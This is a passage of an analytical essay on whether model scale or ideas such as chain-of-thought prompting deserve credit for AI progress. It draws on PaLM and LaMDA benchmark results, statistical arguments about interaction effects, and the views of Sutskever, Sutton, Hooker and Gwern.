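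Other writers have extended and criticised Lewontin's argument. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit for an individual's trait, but allows that one may cause more of the variation in a population. Northcott considers the analysis of variance a poor tool for measuring even that, and proposes a different one. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples blur the distinction between the effects in a statistical table and the measurable factors behind them. The term "scale" can cause the same confusion, because a table can have a row for the larger model without showing whether its parameters or its extra training compute made the difference.

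### When the effects do add up

Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects are additive, so that changing one cause makes the same difference whatever the other is, then the make-up of the population no longer matters. PaLM supplies an example of this as well. These are its scores on ASDiv, a set of varied and mostly easier word problems:

| PaLM model | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
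|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 23.7 | 25.2 |
| 540 billion | 72.1 | 73.9 |

With the same two models and style of prompt as on GSM8K, the larger model adds 48.4 points on this task with one prompt and 48.7 with the other. The interaction is only 0.3 points, so every rule for dividing the credit gives nearly the same answer, and almost all of the improvement can fairly be credited to scale. Whether the credit can be divided therefore depends on the task and has to be checked each time.

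In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much each cause contributed to a result from which cause made more of a difference. When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, a physicist can work out how much each contributed, because both act by exerting force and each force can be calculated without looking at any other particle. Genes and fertiliser don't each add their own inches to a corn plant, so nobody can say how many of one plant's inches came from its genes, even if the two effects are perfectly additive across a field. Comparing plants across the field shows only how much difference a change in each would make.

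For the same reason, the 48 points on ASDiv are what PaLM gained by growing from 8 to 540 billion parameters, not the part of its 73.9 points that comes from size. The small model also needed a network of some size to score 25.2.

In a comparison often attributed to the psychologist Donald Hebb, asking whether genes or environment contribute more to a person's character is like asking whether length or width contributes more to the area of a rectangle. Both are necessary, and no part of the area can be credited to either one alone.

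A change in a rectangle's area can be divided between length and width, but the split in square metres depends on which changes first. Suppose the length grows from 2 to 4 metres and the width from 5 to 15, so that the area grows from 10 to 60 square metres. The extra length accounts for 10 of the added 50 if the length changes first, and 30 if it changes second. In ratios, the order doesn't matter, because doubling the length and tripling the width multiplies the area by six either way. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and length then accounts for 39% of the growth in either order.

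But the same trick fails for the original rectangle, because the share it assigns to length depends on the unit of measurement as well as the rectangle. With logarithms, length would be responsible for 30% of the area in metres (log 2 / log 10) and 46% in centimetres (log 200 / log 100,000).

### Interactions that a new scale removes

Whether two causes interact can depend on how we measure their effects. For example, when PaLM grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters, the prompt's benefit almost doubled in percentage points, but it multiplied the number of right answers by about the same factor in both models.

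| Effect of the prompt on GSM8K | 62 billion parameters | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 20.3 | 39.0 |
| Right answers multiplied by | 3.11 | 3.18 |
| Odds of a right answer multiplied by | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Share of errors removed | 22% | 48% |

The interaction almost disappears when accuracy is measured on a logarithmic scale. Model scale then gets 35% or 36% of the credit for the improvement, depending on which cause is counted first, whereas in percentage points its share ranged from 18% to 57%. On the logarithmic measure, one could reasonably say that the two causes are independent and that the prompt produced most of the improvement.

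But nothing makes the logarithm of accuracy the right measure. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a prompt can't triple it for a model that starts above one third. The odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) have no such ceiling, but the interaction reappears when the effect is measured in odds. It is stronger still when measured by the share of errors removed, which a user who has to check every answer might care about most.

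On MultiArith, the easier set of multi-step problems, the technique can accurately be said to matter either more or less as models grow, depending on the measure. The prompt added more points for the 62-billion-parameter model (66.4) than for the largest model (52.5), but it removed a larger share of the largest model's errors (91%, compared with 72%).

Erdil and Besiroglu checked for this problem by repeating their calculation with log odds, and each share assigned to algorithms changed by at most about 1.5 percentage points. This stability doesn't hold in general. For PaLM's growth from 8 to 540 billion parameters, scale's Shapley share is 63% in percentage points, 75% in log odds and 80% in the logarithm of accuracy.

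Taking logarithms doesn't remove every interaction, even for savings in compute, which are naturally measured as ratios. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the step from LSTM to transformer, together cut compute by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7. The interaction is negative, so dividing the credit requires a rule for which improvements should lose some because they overlap.

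### Interactions that no scale removes

A sign reversal is harder to remove, because it remains after any rescaling that keeps higher scores above lower ones. With a chain of thought, the smallest LaMDA model's GSM8K score fell from 2.6% to 0.4%, while the largest model's rose from 6.5% to 14.3%. If the effects of the prompt and model size were additive on a rescaled score, the prompt would change both models' scores by the same amount, but no such rescaling can turn a fall and a rise into equal changes.

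The argument also covers a technique that has no effect on small models, because rescaling keeps equal scores equal and unequal scores unequal. This matters for PaLM, where the small model's drop in score may be due to chance. Even if the prompt's true effect at 8 billion parameters is zero, rescaling cannot remove the interaction.

If the true effect is slightly positive, say from 4.4% to 4.6%, there is in principle a measurement scale that counts this 0.2-point gain as equal to the largest model's 39.0-point gain. No one would choose such a scale for any other reason, but because it exists, the strict argument works only if the effect is really zero or negative. The LaMDA result is better evidence of that than the PaLM result, because chance can't explain so large a fall. If unfinished answers caused part of the fall, the explanation for the reversal would change, but the reversal would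 remain.

When a technique hurts some models and helps others, changing the performance measure can't make the contributions of scale and technique separate. A single number for what the technique contributes has to average over models where its effect is negative, zero or positive.

### Questions that do have answers

Courts face the same problem when several people cause one injury. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines whether judges could divide responsibility by comparing causes, and starts from the fact that "A was a more important cause than B" has several meanings. Much of the argument about scale and ideas also mixes several questions, at least three of which have definite answers.

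One measure is what a change adds from a stated starting point. Adding a chain of thought to an ordinary prompt gains 39.0 points on GSM8K with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and nothing with the 8-billion-parameter model. Someone already using a chain of thought on the smaller model gains 52.8 points by switching to the larger one. These gains are useful for deciding what to do next, together with what each change costs. They can't serve as shares of a total because they overlap. They add up to 91.8 points, while the total improvement is 52.0.

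We can also ask whether a cause was necessary for a particular result. Only one of the four combinations of PaLM's largest and smallest models with the two prompts scores above 50%, so passing that mark required both the size and the prompt. Passing 15% required only the size. Whether a cause was necessary also depends on the alternatives available. Wei and colleagues list 55% as the best earlier score on GSM8K, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe's group had fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model to pick the best solutions, so a system had already passed 50% without the prompt. The smallest Qwen3 base model later passed 50% without the size, scoring 59.6% with worked examples.

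Finally, when two systems differ in only one respect, that respect explains the whole difference between their scores. The large PaLM model scores 39.0 points higher with a chain of thought than without one because of the prompt. When both models use a chain of thought, it scores 52.8 points higher than the small model because of scale. When two systems differ in both prompt and size, the cause is still clear if only one of those differences favours the higher-scoring system. The 62-billion-parameter model with a chain of thought beats the 540-billion-parameter model without one by 12 points, and the prompt must explain that lead because the higher-scoring model is the smaller one.

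Credit is hard to divide in the case people usually argue about, where the better system has both the larger model and the prompt. Scale alone adds 13.0 points, the prompt alone adds about nothing, and together they add 52.0. Those three numbers are a complete answer for this pair of systems, and saying that scale deserves 63% of the credit is less informative.

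## The arguments for crediting scale, ideas or neither alone

People who agree on every test score can still disagree about credit, because they are often arguing about what held AI back for so long and what a laboratory should fund next.

### The case for scale

The argument for crediting scale is that the ideas behind modern AI were simple and already available but achieved little until models were large enough, so increases in scale determined how fast AI progressed.

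*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "the ideas were all there" and that data and compute were missing. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that the basic methods of deep learning existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, when researchers had larger datasets and faster processors. The 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues traces prompting back to 2018, two years before GPT-3 made it popular. Two groups also trained models on written reasoning in 2021, a year before the chain-of-thought prompt. One trained them to write intermediate results on a scratchpad, and Cobbe's group trained them on worked solutions.

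But a list of old ideas that worked leaves out the ones that didn't, and for decades nobody could tell which were which. Knowing which ideas to scale may have been rarer than having the ideas. Sutskever makes a similar point. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that neither neural networks nor the usual way of training them was new, but that seeing how much a big one could do was a "giant conceptual breakthrough". In his remark about the ideas being there, he also names a third missing ingredient, the conviction that known methods would work with enough data and compute.

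A supporter of scale can answer that somebody would soon have found out. Patel asked how much later the deep learning revolution would have come if Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed about a year, or at most a modest number of years, because processors kept improving, which made large networks easier for anyone to try. He also said that nobody can rerun history to check. Two years later, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he sounded less sure that ideas are plentiful. He told Patel there was some truth in the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap, but also in a reply he had seen on Twitter: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?"

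There is better evidence for the claim that the ideas went unused. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1998 that research on intelligent machines had barely advanced for 30 of its first 50 years, and predicted that it would speed up as computers became cheaper. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, on two graphics cards with a list price of about $500 each.

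Powerful enough hardware can exist before it is affordable, though. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Moravec expected AI researchers to wait a long time for access to powerful enough supercomputers, because the owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. The essay also says that nobody would risk the compute and data needed for models like GPT-3 until a few believers got hold of a few million dollars. Part of the wait was therefore due to a judgement about what deserved the compute, and a better argument might have shortened it.

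### A failure blamed on the design

The best single case for scale is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it saw one solved example. With several examples it reached about 55% on one set of questions, but the advantage disappeared on the official test set. Its developers suggested that the causes might be that GPT-3 reads text in only one direction and that it was trained to predict the next token instead of filling in gaps. They proposed a model of about the same size that could use the text on both sides of a word.

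DeepMind's Chinchilla, which like GPT-3 read in only one direction and had somewhat more training compute, also failed the task. Google's PaLM read in one direction too, but its score rose well above chance when Google increased it from 62 to 540 billion parameters and its training compute about tenfold, to about eight times GPT-3's. Until then, it would have been reasonable to conclude that models of this type couldn't do the task.

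So the redesign wasn't necessary. The result doesn't show that it would have failed or required more than eight times the compute. A laboratory that had followed the developers' advice might have solved the task sooner and more cheaply.

In a 2023 talk on large language models, Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised treating a failed idea as one that "does not work yet", keeping the experiment, and running it again on the next, stronger model. This advice would have helped anyone who tried chain-of-thought prompting on the smallest PaLM model and saw no benefit on GSM8K. But Chung didn't expect scale to be enough. According to ChatTube's *Scaling and Advancements in Large Language Models (in 2023)*, an automatic summary of the talk, he worried that the standard training objective may not suit larger models and proposed that models should learn the objective itself.

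### What set the pace

Sutton argues that making use of computation is the only thing that matters in the long run. Most researchers, he writes, work as if the available computation were fixed, which leaves human knowledge as almost the only way to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

Sutton's examples give ideas more credit than that conclusion does. Summing up the history of games and speech recognition, he credits the change both to more computing power and to the fact that "a means was found" to use it well. The means were ideas: deep search in chess, learning from self-play in Go, and hidden Markov models (a statistical method) in speech. Sutton wants more ideas of this general kind and fewer that build in what people already know. He is comparing two kinds of idea, so his argument doesn't settle how much credit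 a good general method deserves compared with the computation it uses.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* replies that the particular method hardly mattered. It argues that recurrent networks such as LSTMs would probably have worked as well, because the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency.

The size of that advantage weakens the reply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 levels of compute, a transformer needed about 77 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train. At that ratio, matching it with an LSTM would have cost nearly $400 million, and more once the gap's growth with compute is included. In 2020, many researchers thought even GPT-3's cost was hard to justify. The 77-fold estimate relies on extrapolation from small models. A better recurrent design would have narrowed the gap, but that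 design would also count as an idea.

### The case for ideas

Those who credit ideas can use the same models to argue that scale alone was not enough. Training the largest version of PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, yet with an ordinary prompt the model got fewer than one in five GSM8K problems right. The chain-of-thought prompt tripled the share it got right.

Newer models reason in writing without being asked, but developers now train them to do so, using worked solutions and rewards for reasoning that leads to correct answers. The idea behind the prompt is now part of training, so these models don't show that scale alone would have made the prompt unnecessary.

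Both sides also cite how little effort the eight examples took. One researcher wrote them by hand, so they do well on almost any measure of return on effort. Supporters of scale argue that somebody would have had such an easy idea anyway, while supporters of ideas point to how much it achieved for so little work. Only people who already had a large model could get that return, since the same eight examples did not improve the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's results on GSM8K. The method also uses more compute on every answer, because the model writes out its steps.

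The most ambitious argument for ideas is that a better one can replace a great deal of scale. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, defends it in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* gives two of her examples: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. She found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She says that methods such as instruction tuning, chain of thought, distillation, longer prompts and letting models look things up have substituted for compute.

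Hooker's pairs show that parameter count is a poor guide to performance. They are weaker evidence that ideas replaced scale, because scale also includes training data and compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than twice the compute used to train GPT-3, a model with 22 times as many parameters. Some small models also learned from larger ones. Each pair also compares models from different developers. Within a family of models trained on the same text, the larger model usually still performs better.

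A fairer test measures how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This supports the premise without relying on parameter counts. However, a developer could benefit from the reduction only after others had found and tested the better methods, often using a lot of compute.

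The argument also matters for regulation. Rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute are based on the assumption that a model's risks change at that threshold. Hooker (2024) asks whether they do in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. If better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can do, a fixed threshold will go out of date.

### Back to an age of research?

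Sutskever's remarks to Patel in November 2025 drew attention because he had been among the strongest believers in scale. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. In the second period, companies had a pretraining recipe they could simply scale up. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said that today's models most lack the human ability to generalise from little experience. He therefore saw the field returning to research, "just with big computers".

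He also pointed out how little compute some famous ideas had needed. AlexNet used two processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, equivalent by his estimate to about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only gradually, as researchers found that it kept working at larger and larger scales, and that a company with 50 promising ideas would need a lot of compute to find the next transformer among them. Sutskever agreed about the history but still thought that his own company, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, had enough compute to show whether its approach was right. He accepted that building the very best system takes more.

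Models' continued improvement in 2026 is consistent with Sutskever's view. He clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements while "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. But the improvement doesn't show that he was right, because he gave no test for when the missing thing would have arrived.

The evidence is divided on where the recent gains came from. Epoch AI thinks better data probably drove the gains in the year before February 2026, which fits Hooker's argument. But the "secret sauce" study attributed far more to compute than to shared algorithms.

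The results therefore support the "slow death of scaling" in Hooker's title if it means that small models keep catching up with older large ones, as the smallest Qwen3 model did when it matched PaLM on GSM8K, but not if it means that more compute has stopped helping.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as scaling. Sutskever told Patel that, judging from what people were saying on Twitter, companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. But he hesitated to call this scaling, and preferred to ask whether it was the most productive use of the compute. Whether people credit scale or ideas for the progress of reasoning models depends on whether they count this as scaling or regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a new method.

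### The case for neither alone

The remaining position is that scale and technique are complements, so there is no general answer to which deserves the credit. Writers on both sides accept the main premise. The strong scaling hypothesis applies only "once we find a scalable architecture", and Sutton says using human knowledge and using computation need not conflict, although in practice they compete for researchers' time. In 2023, Sutskever told Patel that progress in data, hardware and methods was "very intertwined". Cheaper transistors put computers in people's homes, connecting those computers created the internet, and the internet supplied the training text. The same transistors went into graphics processors for games, which turned out to suit neural networks.

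Scale and ideas also help produce each other. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, DeepMind's researchers valued compute in 2020 mainly as a tool for finding the right algorithms. OpenAI hoped that capable models would attract the money for more compute. A table of four scores can't include these effects, because it only compares models and prompts that already exist.

A planner with a budget still has to choose between scale and ideas, and needs to know how much the next step in each would add. That can usually be worked out, whereas knowing that both matter doesn't settle the choice. Suppose a laboratory's results depend on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and it has $10 million to spend on either more compute or a research project that should make training 25% more efficient.

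| Compute the laboratory already has | Effect of $10 million more compute | Effect of the research project |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | × 2.0 | × 1.25 |
| $100 million | × 1.1 | × 1.25 |

The project and the formula are the same for both laboratories, but the small one should buy compute and the large one should do the research. Neither needs to know what share of past progress came from ideas, and dividing the budget according to that share would be a mistake. If the new method saves more at larger scale, buying compute also makes the research more valuable, so the order in which a laboratory does the two matters.

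Real planners face more uncertainty than this. Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling because it is a "very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas a manager who funds research can only tell the researchers to come up with something. A laboratory might reasonably choose the smaller but safer improvement, so heavy spending on compute is weak evidence that compute contributes more than ideas do.

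In some cases, credit can be divided between the idea and scale. Several updates to the transformer since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale that researchers have tested, so their contribution doesn't depend on having a large model. Other gains come from scale with no new technique. The largest PaLM model beat chance on Word in Context with the same kind of prompt that smaller models had received, and on the easy word problems of ASDiv, almost all the improvement came from size, whichever prompt the model received. Whether neither deserves the credit alone therefore depends on the technique and the task, and researchers can test it by comparing results with and without each cause.

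### Can any result count against these views?

When a technique fails in small models and works in large ones, a supporter of scale will say that scale made it work. If a small model later succeeds, the supporter can credit its long training or the larger model that taught it. If a new design succeeds, the supporter can say the old one would have worked with more compute, and if everything fails, that the models are still too small. Wei and colleagues' survey describes tasks that no model can do as "prime candidates for future emergence", and Chung's "yet" has no deadline. Both are sensible advice to researchers, because rerunning an old experiment takes little effort, but neither is evidence for scale until somebody names the task and the amount of compute.

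Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that supporters of the strong scaling hypothesis write an "empty check" when they appeal to the unpredictability of new abilities. They ask supporters to name the exact abilities a larger model will gain before training it. The weaker claim, that loss keeps falling with scale, can be proved wrong because the curve might flatten. But they find that claim uninteresting, because people care about loss only as a possible sign of abilities.

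The same gap appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay extrapolates that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reduce the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but its author doesn't know what such a model would be able to do and hasn't heard of anyone who does.

Its author, Gwern Branwen, accuses the critics of the same fault. He says they explained confidently why larger networks would fail, gave no numbers that could prove them wrong, and called the results boring when the networks succeeded. He asks them what number on what task would change their minds.

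Someone who credits ideas can also explain any result. They can say that a large model that fails needed a new idea, and they can always find an idea to credit for a success, because every training run involves choices about text, design and optimiser. They can also deny that the success is real. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay written after GPT-3 appeared, forecasts that larger models will stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities and that little will come of it. But it also says that any improvement will consist of text that *sounds* like the product of abstract reasoning, which would allow a supporter of this view to dismiss higher scores.

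Scores did rise, and by late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 could solve 91% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it reasoned in writing. The essay's defenders could argue that reinforcement learning caused the improvement and that a model that was only larger would have disappointed. Supporters of scale could reply that reinforcement learning worked because the base model was already strong. The essay's forecast doesn't settle this, because it didn't specify which changes besides size were allowed.

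More specific claims have been more useful because experiments could test them. GPT-3's developers proposed a cause and a remedy for the model's failure on Word in Context, and PaLM's result showed that the remedy wasn't needed. Another claim was that small models can't learn to reason from their own attempts because of their size. It failed on the Countdown game, where Gandhi's group got a small Llama model to catch up with Qwen without enlarging it.

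The idea that chain of thought is only a way of spending more compute on each answer was also testable. Writing rows of dots before answering did not help LaMDA or PaLM, which was evidence against the idea.
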